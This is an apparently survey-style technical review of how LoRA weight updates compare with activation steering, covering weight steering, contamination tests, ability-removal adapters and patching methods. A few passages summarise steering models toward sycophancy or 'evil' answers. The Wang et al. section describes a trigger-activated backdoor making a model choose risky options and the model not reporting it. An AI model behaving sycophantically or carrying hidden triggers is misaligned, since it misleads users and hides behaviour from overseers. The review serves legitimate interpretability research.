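Reversal can only suppress behavior that the base model already shows to some extent. GPT-2, for example, wrote some toxic text before fine-tuning, so there was toxicity to reduce. If an adapter teaches a model a secret password that the base model never produces, subtracting the update has nothing to suppress, so a flat curve below λ = 0 is not evidence against the adapter's role at positive λ.

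### Contrastive weight steering

An update trained towards a trait also contains whatever else the training examples taught. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, tries to remove this by training a second adapter towards the opposite trait. The steered weights are

W + λ(ΔW₊ − ΔW₋)

To make the training data, they gave a model a system prompt that asked for the trait or its opposite and recorded the model's answers to simple questions. They removed the system prompt before training, so the adapters had to learn the behaviour without it. The difference between two adapters has to be computed from the products BA, not the separate factors, and it can have up to twice the rank of either update.

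An earlier paper, *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022), used the difference between two fine-tuned models to move a pre-trained model towards positive or negative sentiment. Unlike the interpolation that Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis used, this subtraction removes whatever the two updates share. If the updates are S + T₊ and S + T₋, where S is the shared part, subtraction gives T₊ − T₋, whereas interpolation gives S + tT₊ + (1 − t)T₋, which keeps S at full strength for every t.

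Fierro and Roger compared the method with persona vectors, a form of activation steering that adds the difference between average activations with and without a trait. They tested three behaviours:

- **Sycophancy.** On questions unlike the training data, weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer rather than its tone. It also did better at correcting a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right, when they tested it on problems where the suggestion was always wrong.
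- **"Evil" answers.** Weight steering carried over better to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering caused more mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice, although the results depended heavily on the question format.
- **Refusal.** After training a model never to refuse school math problems, they tried to restore its refusals of harmful requests written in the same style. Weight steering worked, while activation steering with the same refusal data did not. Simply mixing refusals into the training data also worked surprisingly well.

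This comparison may underrate activation steering, because it includes only one way of finding the vector. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a vector computed from average activations reached 53% on Gemma's psychopathy test, where the base model scored 50%. A trained vector scored 97% and a trained LoRA 100%. Much of the advantage could therefore come from training the intervention rather than placing it in the weights.

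Comparisons also need to match the strength of the interventions. In one informal follow-up by another researcher, a variant of weight steering reduced a model's deference to authority by 0.89 on a logit scale and its concern for care, an unintended side effect, by 0.49. An average-activation vector reduced them by 1.93 and 1.72. The weight method's side effect was smaller relative to its intended effect, but it ran at a weaker setting, and the figures varied widely between questions.

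Subtraction should cancel features common to both sets of answers, such as their length, format and topics. This can happen even if the two adapters learned those features in different weights. If each update alone raises the probability of a certain format by the same amount, adding one and subtracting the other leaves it roughly unchanged. But this holds only while the effects are close to linear, because at large λ the terms in λ² no longer cancel.

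Any systematic difference between the two sets of answers remains after the subtraction. If sycophantic answers are also warmer or contain fewer corrections, scaling the difference strengthens those features along with sycophancy. Chance differences between the training runs remain too. An experimenter could estimate their effect by subtracting two adapters trained on the same answers with different seeds, then adding that difference at the same size. Testing ΔW₊ and −ΔW₋ separately is also useful, because the opposite adapter may produce most of the effect.

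### LeakScale and matched adapters

A second adapter can also serve as a trained control, like those described earlier, with no weights subtracted. In *LeakScale*, a study of benchmark contamination, Singh (2026) asks how much a model's score rises when its training data includes information about the test.

Singh wrote 2,048 families of small programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task offers four possible values and a key, and only a private registry links the key to the right value. A model that wasn't trained on these links can only guess, so it should score 25%. Singh trained adapter A on the links for half of the families in each language and adapter B on the links for the other half, with otherwise identical training data. The effect is the average difference in accuracy between the adapter trained on a family's answer and the one that wasn't. Singh fixed the adapter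 scale λ for each model and language before the main runs.

| Model and language | λ | Unexposed | Exposed | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 0.313 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 0.406 | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 0.438 | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 0.281 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) |

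The unexposed adapters scored almost exactly at chance, which is good evidence that the answers hadn't leaked into their training data. The gap remained after rewording (3.2 to 10.3 points) and after renaming tables or fields (2.8 to 5.6 points).

Singh treats the variation between rows as a real difference between combinations of model and benchmark. However, the two largest effects occurred at the two largest scales, and Gemma's SQL test also used a much higher sampling temperature. Separating the model's susceptibility from the strength of the adapter would require a curve of accuracy against λ for each row. Singh trained each adapter only once, so the intervals cover only variation between task families.

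LeakScale estimates the effect of exposing a model to a particular set of training examples. Both adapters stay intact, so it doesn't test any component or show where the model stores the links. One could extend the design by removing the same layer's update from both adapters and measuring the gap again. Damage that affects exposed and unexposed families equally would cancel, so a smaller gap would suggest that the layer helps the model recall the answers. But the unexposed scores are already at chance, so one would also need an unrelated task to detect general damage.

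### SCALPEL and adapters trained to remove an ability

In the experiments so far, the adapter learned a behaviour and the experimenter then perturbed it. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) instead train an adapter to be the perturbation. To find where an ordinary model, Llama-3.2-1B, encodes an ability such as translation, they look for a small weight change that removes that ability and little else.

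Their adapters have rank 2 and cover the attention and MLP matrices. For each question, the main part of the training loss is

log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

The training loss also includes three penalties. The first is the average over general text of ‖(α/r)BAh‖², the squared size of the adapter's output, where h is the input to the adapted matrix. It trains the adapter to have little effect outside the target task. The other two keep the adapter's weights small and encourage many of them to be near zero.

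Fu's group compared SCALPEL with eight existing methods for finding important parts of a model, including activation patching, gradients and probes. These methods only locate components, so the researchers added noise to the ten highest-ranked ones and limited SCALPEL to ten as well. The table compares SCALPEL with whichever of the eight reduced target accuracy most. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, the perplexity and the average score on 24 general tasks, in that order. The unmodified model has a perplexity of 11.1 and a general score of 0.50.

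| Target ability | SCALPEL | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 / 11.2 / 0.49 | 18 / 12.3 / 0.45 |
| Common sense | 21 / 11.2 / 0.47 | 18 / 27.1 / 0.18 |
| Indirect object identification | 43 / 11.2 / 0.49 | 38 / 104 / 0.04 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 / 11.1 / 0.50 | 25 / 16.6 / 0.38 |
| Analogies | 20 / 11.1 / 0.48 | 11 / 15.3 / 0.38 |

(Indirect object identification means completing sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to" with the right name.)

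SCALPEL's advantage is that it avoids damage outside the target task. The differences in target accuracy are mostly small. Each test set has only 20 to 40 questions, so a gap of two or three points is about one question. The comparison also favours SCALPEL because it is trained to preserve general text, while random noise is not optimised for this. A fairer comparison would use an adapter trained with the same penalties to disrupt an arbitrary set of answers.

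### Does an optimised perturbation find the existing mechanism?

Training that accepts any weight change that lowers a score may find a new way to break the behaviour instead of finding the mechanism that normally produces it. The model trained to predict toxic comments badly is an extreme case. SCALPEL's penalties prevent damage that severe, but subtler versions of the problem remain.

Some of its results look more like reversed answers than lost abilities. In a wider test on 24 tasks with the instruction-tuned version of the model, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% in mathematical computation and from 82.5% to 0% in dialogue. Each question compares one correct answer with one wrong one, so a model that could no longer distinguish them should get about half right. To score 0%, it has to give the wrong answer a higher probability every time. This can happen because the loss, as written, keeps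 falling as the wrong answer becomes more probable than the correct one. In one example of indirect object identification, the probability of the correct name minus that of the wrong name went from 0.312 to −0.224.

An advantage of zero is also ambiguous. When asked for the German word for "sun", the original model gave "Sonne" a probability 0.923 higher than "Mond" (moon). With the adapter, the difference was 0.000. Both words may have become equally likely answers, or both may have become nearly impossible because the adapter suppresses any direct answer to a question in that form, which would leave the model's knowledge of German intact.

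The penalty on general text could encourage such a shortcut, because an adapter can keep the penalty low by detecting the format of the target questions and interfering only when that format appears. The model may have had no such detector before, in which case the adapter's location would show where the task is easy to interrupt rather than where the model normally performs it.

Fu's group offer some evidence for their interpretation. Adapters trained to impair related abilities had similar weights, and the layers with the largest updates roughly matched expectations from linguistics, with word forms in early layers and syntax in later ones. These patterns would be surprising if each adapter damaged the model in an arbitrary way. But related tasks can also share question formats, which would make their adapters similar under the shortcut explanation too.

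Fu and colleagues also cite the effect of adapter rank as support for the idea that abilities occupy a few dimensions. Rank-2 adapters lowered accuracy on all five main tasks. Rank-8 adapters usually lowered it no further, and on common sense they lowered it by only 3 points, against 21 at rank 2. But a rank-8 adapter can represent every rank-2 update with six of its terms at zero, so the smaller drop at rank 8 must come from training. If α stayed at 16, the factor α/r was four times smaller at rank 8, which could be part of the reason. Fu and colleagues concede that the rank-2 subspace is "not necessarily the unique or minimal causal representation".

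The adapters show that a small weight change can disrupt each task with little effect on general text. But as with the optimised masks in model grafting, this doesn't identify the weights the model normally relies on.

A scaling test would help distinguish between the explanations. If a SCALPEL adapter erases the information needed to choose between two answers, accuracy should fall to about 50% as λ increases and then level off. If the adapter adds a preference for wrong answers, accuracy should fall past 50% towards zero. Testing the same adapter on reworded questions, as Singh did with LeakScale, would show whether its effect depends on the format. If an adapter removed the model's ability to translate, the model should also fail to translate when asked during an ordinary conversation.

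## When is a weight change equivalent to an activation change?

A rank-one term adds the vector s·b(aᵀx) to the output of its matrix, where x is the matrix's input and s = α/r. Removing the term has exactly the same effect as subtracting that vector from the output at every token. Likewise, removing the whole update has the same effect as subtracting ΔWx.

The subtracted output has to be computed from the current input. An experimenter who removes only one term on a fixed text could save its output in advance, because a matrix's input depends only on earlier parts of the model. But removing a term in layer 5 changes the input to layer 10, so outputs saved for layer 10 would be out of date. Saved outputs also stop matching once the model generates different text.

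### Fixed steering vectors

A rank-one term is a steering vector whose coefficient depends on the input, as Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) note in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*.

It acts like a fixed steering vector when aᵀx is nearly constant. Suppose aᵀx has mean μ and standard deviation σ across tokens. Replacing the term with the constant vector sμb leaves an error whose average squared size, as a fraction of the term's own, is

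σ²/(μ² + σ²)

The constant's error is about 1% if μ = 3 and σ = 0.3, and 99% if μ = 0.3 and σ = 3. Even a 1% error can matter if it falls on the few tokens that decide the answer.

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an adapter's rank-one terms as conditional steering, where the rows of A detect concepts and the columns of B push the model in the corresponding directions. The algebra is right, but above rank 1 the same weight change can be written with different rows, so it doesn't follow that any particular row detects a concept.

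Xu and colleagues write all these interventions as one formula. If c is the bias, a constant that some modules add to their output, the perturbed output is

(W + m₁ΔW)x + (c + m₂Δc)

Adding a fixed steering vector to a matrix's output at every token is equivalent to a weight change, because it is the same as adding the vector to the bias. A LoRA changes the matrix itself. Its effect on the output generally varies with the input x, so a fixed vector can't reproduce it.

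Constant vectors can still work about as well as adapters for simple traits. Xu's group tested ten concepts, using a language model to score how strongly each concept appeared in the answers, from 0 to 2. With ordinary fine-tuning loss, trained vectors scored 1.70 on Gemma-2-9B-IT and 1.58 on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 1.76 and 1.49 for LoRA. The team caution that they mainly tested attributes such as style and sentiment, and left complex reasoning over several turns largely unexplored.

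### Own change and inherited change

Activation patching can also compare two models on the same text, by replacing a module's output in the adapted model with its output in the base model. This undoes more of fine-tuning's effect than removing the adapter from that module does.

For a linear module, the adapted output is (W + ΔW)x_adapted and the base output is Wx_base. Adding and subtracting Wx_adapted splits the difference into two parts:

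(W + ΔW)x_adapted − Wx_base = ΔWx_adapted + W(x_adapted − x_base)

Fine-tuning can change a module's output in two ways. The module's own change comes from its altered weights, and its inherited change comes from the altered input it receives from earlier layers. Patching in the base model's output removes both changes, whereas switching off the module's adapter removes only the module's own change.

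Take a module with a single weight, W = 2, and an adapter update, ΔW = 0.5. Its input is x_base = 1 in the base model and x_adapted = 1.4 in the adapted model, so its output is 2 × 1 = 2 in the base model and 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 in the adapted model. Patching the base output into the adapted model therefore lowers the module's output by 1.5. Removing only this module's adapter gives 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, a drop of 0.7. The other 0.8 comes from the change in the module's input, which is caused by adapters earlier in the model.

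The update's own change also depends on whether the test starts from the base model or the adapted model. Inserting the same update into the base model adds only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The remaining 0.2 is the update's response to the change in its input, ΔW(x_adapted − x_base), which appears only when the earlier updates are also active. This is another reason the results of removal and insertion tests can differ.

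Patching a module's activations can have a large effect even if the module has no adapter and its weights never changed. That effect helps show where the new behaviour passes through the model, but it would be a false positive in a search for the modules that fine-tuning altered.

The same split works for a nonlinear module. We run the base version of the module on the adapted input. Subtracting this result from the adapted output gives the own change, and subtracting the base output from this result gives the inherited change.

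The tests differ in other ways too:

| | Removing an update | Patching from the base model | Fixed steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | All | Often one position | All or chosen positions |
| Value | Recomputed from the current input | Saved from another run | The same every time |
| Inputs | Any | The text used in both runs | Any |
| Inherited change | Stays | Goes too | Stays |

An experimenter can remove some of these differences by keeping the adapter unmerged and switching off an update at only one token, or by patching activations at every token. Patching during generation is harder because the two models may soon generate different texts, leaving no matching activation to copy.

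Patching the residual stream after layer 10 with its base-model values at every token of a fixed text is exactly equivalent to switching off all adapter updates in layers 1 to 10, even if those layers contain many adapted modules. This is because later layers receive all their input through that stream. Patching only the last token is not equivalent, because attention in later layers still uses the adapted activations of earlier tokens.

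The residual stream has no weights, so no single LoRA update corresponds to a patch there. *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training low-rank edits to the activations themselves. One version replaces an activation h with h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), which the paper describes as LoRA applied directly to hidden representations. The edits apply only at chosen layers and to a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, whereas an ordinary adapter acts on every token.

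### What steering can imitate in a gated MLP

With a nonlinear module, the answer depends on where one adds the vector. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* for the gated MLP, the kind that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use. Its output is

y = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here h is the input, φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and W_g, W_u and W_d are the gate, up and down matrices. If updates to all three are small, one can ignore products of updates, and the output changes by approximately

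Δy ≈ ΔW_d m + W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

Now leave the weights alone and add a small vector δ to the input. The output changes by approximately

Δy ≈ W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g δ) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u δ)]

The expressions in square brackets have the same form. Steering before the MLP can therefore approximate updates to the gate and up matrices if some δ satisfies both W_g δ ≈ ΔW_g h and W_u δ ≈ ΔW_u h. These conditions are hard to meet because the same δ must satisfy both, and the right-hand sides change with every token.

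The down matrix's term, ΔW_d m, has no counterpart in the second expression. Adila and Cooper argue in an earlier post, *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, that steering before the MLP can't reach any part of this term outside the space spanned by the columns of W_d. But those columns normally span the whole output space, because the inner layer of an MLP is usually several times wider than the residual stream. A δ chosen freely for each token could therefore often imitate an update to the down matrix as well. In practice, though, the required δ would vary with the token in a complicated way and might be too large for the approximation to hold.

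A steering vector chosen separately for each token and added after the MLP can reproduce any change in the MLP's output, including one caused by changing the down matrix. A fixed vector can do so only if the change is the same at every token.

Adila's group recommends steering after the whole block, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. They report that the MLP's output has only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the block's output in a Llama model, and infer that steering the MLP misses much of what fine-tuning changes. But this ratio compares the sizes of the outputs, not the sizes of the changes fine-tuning made to them.

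If no other operation comes between the MLP's output and its addition to the residual stream, adding a fixed vector to the output gives the same sum as adding it to the residual stream just afterward. The position matters when the added vector depends on the activation at that point, since the residual stream contains information that the MLP's output may lack.

Steering and weight changes can produce different functions. Let a one-dimensional block compute x + F(x), where the MLP F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Changing the weight on F from 1 to α gives x + αF(x), while linear steering after the block gives β(x + F(x)). With α = 2, the weight change raises the output at x = 1 from 2 to 3 and leaves the output at x = −1 unchanged. Steering needs β = 1.5 to match the first result, but this changes the output at x = −1 from −1 to −1.5. The functions differ because steering can't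 scale F(x) without also scaling the x that bypasses the MLP, which the weight change can't alter.

Adila and Cooper found a similar limit in practice. They computed the exact difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations after each block. Adding these differences to the base model's activations reproduces the fine-tuned model by definition. The differences lay close to a low-dimensional space, but replacing them with the best linear function of the base activation often left the output probabilities further from the fine-tuned model's than ReFT did.

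Steering adapters trained directly on the task do much better. Across six benchmarks and four models, Adila and colleagues' rank-8 version came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while a version with only fixed vectors fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points. Both gaps were larger for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists, where it scored 77.1% with full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the rank-8 version and 65.3% with fixed vectors. A rank-one adapter scored 63.6%, so letting the input set the strength of a single direction did not close the gap.

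These scores show that steering can learn the tasks, but they don't test the first-order equivalence, since the steering adapters may solve the tasks differently from the fine-tuned weights. The researchers also acknowledge that their analysis is local and may not hold for large changes.

### Narrow fine-tuning as a constant shift

The activations of some fine-tuned models seem to differ from those of their base models by something close to a constant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. They ran each model and its base model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the fine-tuned models'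 activations made the models write text that resembled their fine-tuning data, even in response to unrelated requests.

To test the direction's causal role, they put the base model's activation back along it and left everything else as it was:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

Here P projects onto the average difference. In models trained on false facts, the intervention made the training text harder to predict, as expected if they rely on the direction. On ordinary pretraining text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the shift was partly overfitting, but Gemma3 1B's predictions got worse on both kinds of text. Minder's group suggest that fine-tuning had changed this model so much that it had come to depend on the direction.

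Replacing 50 random directions had almost no effect. But each one captures only a tiny part of the change, as did the random directions that Sato's group used. A better control would therefore use other directions along which the two models differ by a similar amount.

The test also doesn't show that the shift is constant, because it removes the whole difference along one direction, including any part that varies from token to token. It removes both new changes and those carried forward from earlier layers, so it doesn't show which updates caused the shift.

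The shift depends heavily on the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened it substantially, and with two unrelated texts for every training text, the effect of steering was close to the baseline. Llama 3.2 1B lost the readable shift at the lower ratio but also learned the false facts less well. Constant shifts may therefore be common in models trained on one narrow subject and much weaker in models trained on varied data.

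Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined LoRA more directly in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. Out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to draw conclusions from facts scattered across its training data. For example, a model trained on distances between "City 12345" and other cities may later identify City 12345 as Tokyo. Wang's group trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B, including some that changed only the down matrix of a single layer.

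They recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1, so the adapter mostly used one direction, although it could have used 64.

An adapter that changes activations along a single direction may not be adding a constant vector, because the size or even the sign of the change may vary between inputs. Any rank-one adapter would score exactly 1 on this measure, however strongly its output depended on the input. The study also lacks a random adapter for comparison, which matters because Gröger and colleagues found that random adapters also change activations in nearly the same direction for different inputs.

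Wang's group therefore tested a fixed vector derived from the adapter's output. In the task of identifying an unnamed numerical function, these vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on all the tasks without a backdoor. However, the researchers chose where to add them. In the function and city tasks, they added the vector only at the code name, a condition that the adapter had to learn for itself.

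The constant-shift explanation applies mainly to the study's single-layer adapters, because adapters on every layer learned the function and city tasks but showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on them. Retraining a steering vector with another seed also produced a vector with low cosine similarity to the first, so it is hard to treat any one vector as what the model learned.

A fixed vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the input. In another task, a model had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Adding one vector at the last token gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector may change the last token's attention query so that this token picks up information from the trigger when there is one. Restoring the base model's queries in all layers stopped the trigger from working, which supports this explanation.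 But neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, so the experiment is evidence only about the conditional behaviour.

### When a constant can replace a varying update

A constant vector can replace an adapter even if the adapter's output varies with the input. Kunda and colleagues convert LoRA updates to steering vectors by calculating how fast a layer's activation changes as λ increases from zero, then averaging this rate over many inputs. Because the rate differs between inputs, averaging adds a second error to the one from curvature. They prove that the mean square of this second error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample and Q limits how quickly the rate can change with the input. A single vector can therefore be a poor substitute for even a very weak adapter when the prompts are varied.

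The average isn't always the best constant, however. Meral's group studied image generators that others had improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for qualities such as correctly spelled text. They added fixed vectors to the original generators, using the same ones for every prompt, token and random seed. (The vectors did differ between layers and between early and late steps of image generation.)

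Vectors equal to the average activation change recovered 12% to 79% of the improvement in six image models. Vectors trained to reproduce the improved model's output recovered 90% to 96%. For spelling, the trained vectors kept 96% of their benefit after their component along the average change was removed, so they worked largely through other directions.

The fixed vectors contained no information about which words to draw, so the original generator had to supply it. In one of the models, Meral's group traced the effect to the information that passes from the text tokens to the image tokens through attention. Restoring the original text keys and values removed most of the gains in spelling and preference scores, both for the fixed vectors and the models trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests the two kinds of change act through the same route, although other changes along that route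 could have similar results.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides similar evidence from language models. It trained a single steering vector at one layer and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. At many layers, one vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. But by the time the shift from an early vector reached later layers, it was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there, and the last layer's vector changed the final activations in a different direction from the earlier ones. Quite different activation changes can therefore produce similar scores, so a successful vector may not resemble the change that fine-tuning made.

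## Do weight and activation tests point to the same components?

Activation patching between two models may identify different components than a weight test, because it also captures changes passed on from earlier modules. The first altered module receives the same input in both models, so the two tests should give the same result there. Their results can differ at later modules, where more of the change may come from earlier modules.

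### Weight patching in instruction-tuned models

Sun and colleagues ran both tests on three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. The tuned models were fully fine-tuned, without adapters. The tasks come from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as answering entirely in capital letters or without commas.

The weight test was the single-component insertion described earlier. The activation test ran the base model on the same prompt and overwrote the activation of one attention head or MLP neuron with its value from the tuned model.

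They needed a finer score than whether a long answer obeys an instruction, so they built one from activations. They ran the tuned model on the same prompts with and without an instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one token position, which gave one direction per layer. They kept the layer where adding the direction to the base model most helped it follow the instruction. This layer was in the middle or later part of the model. The score m is the similarity between a model's residual stream at that layer and the chosen direction.

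The weight test therefore depends on an activation measurement. A component scores only if it moves the base model's internal state towards that of the tuned model, so weights that made the model follow instructions in some other way would score nothing. Components after the chosen layer can't affect this score, so Sun's group assessed them using KL divergence from the tuned model's predictions. The score also limited which tasks they could study, because only six of the IFEval tasks gave a direction that worked reliably.

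On the capital-letters task, the main example, activation patching scored heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons highest. Weight patching tended to rank neurons in the early layers highest, and the two methods shared few top-ranked components. The team then removed the top-ranked components as groups and, separately, restored them by copying their tuned weights into the base model.

| Components | Removal | Restoration in the base model |
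|---|---|---|
| Heads before the scored layer, ranked by activation patching | Removing a few sharply reduces performance | Limited recovery |
| Neurons before the scored layer, ranked by weight patching | Larger loss | Much larger recovery |
| Heads after the scored layer | Some matter | Weak recovery |
| Neurons after the scored layer | Rapid loss | Large recovery |

Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons store what the model learned from instruction tuning, middle-layer heads collect that signal and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output. They also found that the important heads in the tuned model attend much more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model do.

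### Why the two rankings differ

The rankings disagree less than they seem to. A first-layer neuron receives almost the same input in both models, apart from any changes to the token embeddings or to that layer's attention, so patching its output at every token should have nearly the same effect as replacing its weights. These neurons are therefore probably still important under activation patching, but rank lower because the middle-layer heads score higher. A head's activation in the tuned model also includes the effects of all the changes before it. Comparing each neuron's two scores, rather than its two ranks, would test this explanation.

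The weak recovery from restoring heads has a similar explanation. Restoration copies a head's weights but not the changes in its inputs, which may have caused its high activation score. A head whose weights never changed could rank first in activation patching, and restoring it would recover nothing.

But weak recovery doesn't show that the heads' altered weights are unimportant. If tuning taught a head to read a new signal from the early neurons, inserting the head's weights alone would do little, as in an AND gate. The description of the method uses the same weight replacement for removal and restoration. If removal meant reverting the heads to their base weights, the sharp loss implies that the altered weights were needed. Calling the heads mere relays would then understate what they learned. (If removal meant zeroing them, the loss would include whatever the heads already did before tuning.)

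The weight test can also understate the role of attention heads. Sun's group replaced a head's query and output weights but not its key and value weights, because several query heads can share those. A head's activation reflects changes to all four. If tuning mainly changed a head's value weights, the activation test would detect the change but the weight test would not, and the head would again look like a relay.

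To check whether the early neurons supply the heads' input, the team traced backwards from each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. For each head, they listed the neurons whose weight changes should most improve its input, then compared this list with the neurons that weight patching had found directly. The table shows the overlap, averaged over six tasks.

| Model | Best-matching head | Average of top 5 heads | Average of all 20 heads |
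|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 49.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 50.5% | 36.5% |

These figures are too high to be chance, since even the smallest model has more than 200,000 neurons and two random lists of a thousand would barely overlap. However, the two tests aren't independent. The tracing method multiplies each neuron's weight change by a gradient, so a neuron whose weights changed a lot is more likely to appear on both lists. Tracing back from 20 randomly chosen heads would show how much overlap the shared weight changes produce alone. The capital-letters task is also the most favourable example. Its average overlap across all 20 heads is the highest of any task in every model (51% in the smallest), while the average for one other task is as low as 21%.

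Two further experiments measured instruction following, so their results don't depend on the activation direction. When Sun's group restored the weights of only the top 5% of heads and neurons, the base models recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' accuracy, and components chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching. This is good evidence that weight patching finds useful weights, but weaker evidence that it finds better components in general, because the experiment inserts weights and weight patching ranks components by the effect of doing so. In the other experiment, the group restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one task and tested the model on all six tasks. The gain was usually largest on the task used to choose the neurons, so the neurons are at least partly specific to that task.

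They also count model merging as support. They merged several fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-13B, giving each version more weight in the components where its patching score was high. Merging a code model and an instruction model this way gave 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for plain averaging. But the instruction model alone scored only 35.5%, and preserving its important components can't by itself explain a gain of more than 18 points. The result is therefore better evidence that the merging rule is useful than evidence of where the ability is stored.

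### Accuracy and speed of the gradient estimate

Sun and colleagues checked their gradient estimate by comparing its top-ranked components with those from exact weight patching, averaging over the six tasks. The times are for three RTX 4090 graphics cards.

| Model | Shared top 20 heads | Time for heads, exact and estimated | Shared top 1,000 neurons | Time for neurons, exact and estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
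| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 6 minutes, 4 seconds | 80.1% | 25 hours, 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 18 minutes, 5 seconds | 53.3% | 5.6 days, 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 52 minutes, 16 seconds | 49.0% | 20 days, 28 seconds |

The estimate misses about seven of the 20 most important heads. The exact test for heads takes under an hour even for the largest model, so there is little reason to accept that error. For neurons the estimate is hard to avoid, but in the largest model it misses half of the top 1,000. Model size may not be the only cause, because the 13B model has more than twice as many neurons as the 3B model, and picking the same number from a larger set is harder.

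A missed neuron does no harm if it still gets an exact test later. In the 13B model, the exact test takes roughly three seconds per neuron, so retesting the 5,000 neurons with the highest estimates would take under five hours. The success of this procedure depends on how many of the true top 1,000 are among those 5,000, which should be more than the 49% in the table. An experimenter can estimate the number by running the exact test on a random sample of neurons outside the 5,000.

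These figures may not hold for adapters and need to be checked there. The estimate is more accurate when the weight change is small or the score is close to linear, and an adapter may differ from a full fine-tune in both respects.

### MLPs that have no adapter

The Llama experiments can't cleanly separate a component's own change from change it inherits from earlier components, because instruction tuning altered every kind of component. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* used a simpler design, training rank-8 adapters only on the query, key and value matrices of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. The MLP weights stayed the same, so any weight test of an MLP would give exactly zero.

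The study ablated the output of each MLP and each attention module in turn and measured the change in top-token probability. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention for 41.6%. The MLP share varied only from 57.3% to 59.5% across four datasets (Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue).

The study calls this "MLP dominance", although it also explains that the MLPs only transmit changes that begin in attention. Training did not change the MLP weights, so a reader who took the label as a statement about weights would look for the adapter's effect in the wrong modules.

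Even as a measure of transmission, 58.4% is hard to interpret, because ablating an MLP also removes whatever it contributed before fine-tuning. MLPs account for almost the same share of the effect, 56.2% to 60.0%, in a reference measurement without LoRA reported in an appendix. The study also ranked layers by the effect of zeroing their modules in the base model and by their contribution in the adapted model. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.63 to 0.89 across five adapter configurations. The paper treats this as a reason to use base-model importance to decide where to train, but it could equally mean that both measurements mostly reflect how much the model depends on each layer regardless of fine-tuning.

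The appendix also describes a better test, activation patching from the base model. The researchers recorded each module's output with the adapter off. They then turned the adapter on and replaced one module's output at a time with the recorded version, while the rest of the adapted model ran as usual. Patching the MLP this way keeps its original computation and removes only what the adapter changed.

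| Dataset | MLP share, rank 8 | MLP share, rank 16 | Reference without LoRA | Difference at rank 8 in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 62.4% | 62.5% | 58.1% | 4.3 (2.6 to 6.1) |
| Code | 63.8% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 3.8 (2.4 to 5.2) |
| Dialogue | 62.5% | 62.2% | 56.2% | 6.3 (4.6 to 8.0) |

Since the MLPs' weights are unchanged, everything this test attributes to them is inherited.

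The difference from the reference, in the last column, is less informative because it compares two kinds of intervention as well as two models. Replacing an output with its adapter-off version would change nothing in a model without an adapter, so the reference must come from some other intervention, presumably zeroing. The shares also don't divide the adapter's effect into separate portions. A change made by one value matrix in layer 3 can pass through the MLPs of many later layers, and it then counts toward the share of each of those MLPs.

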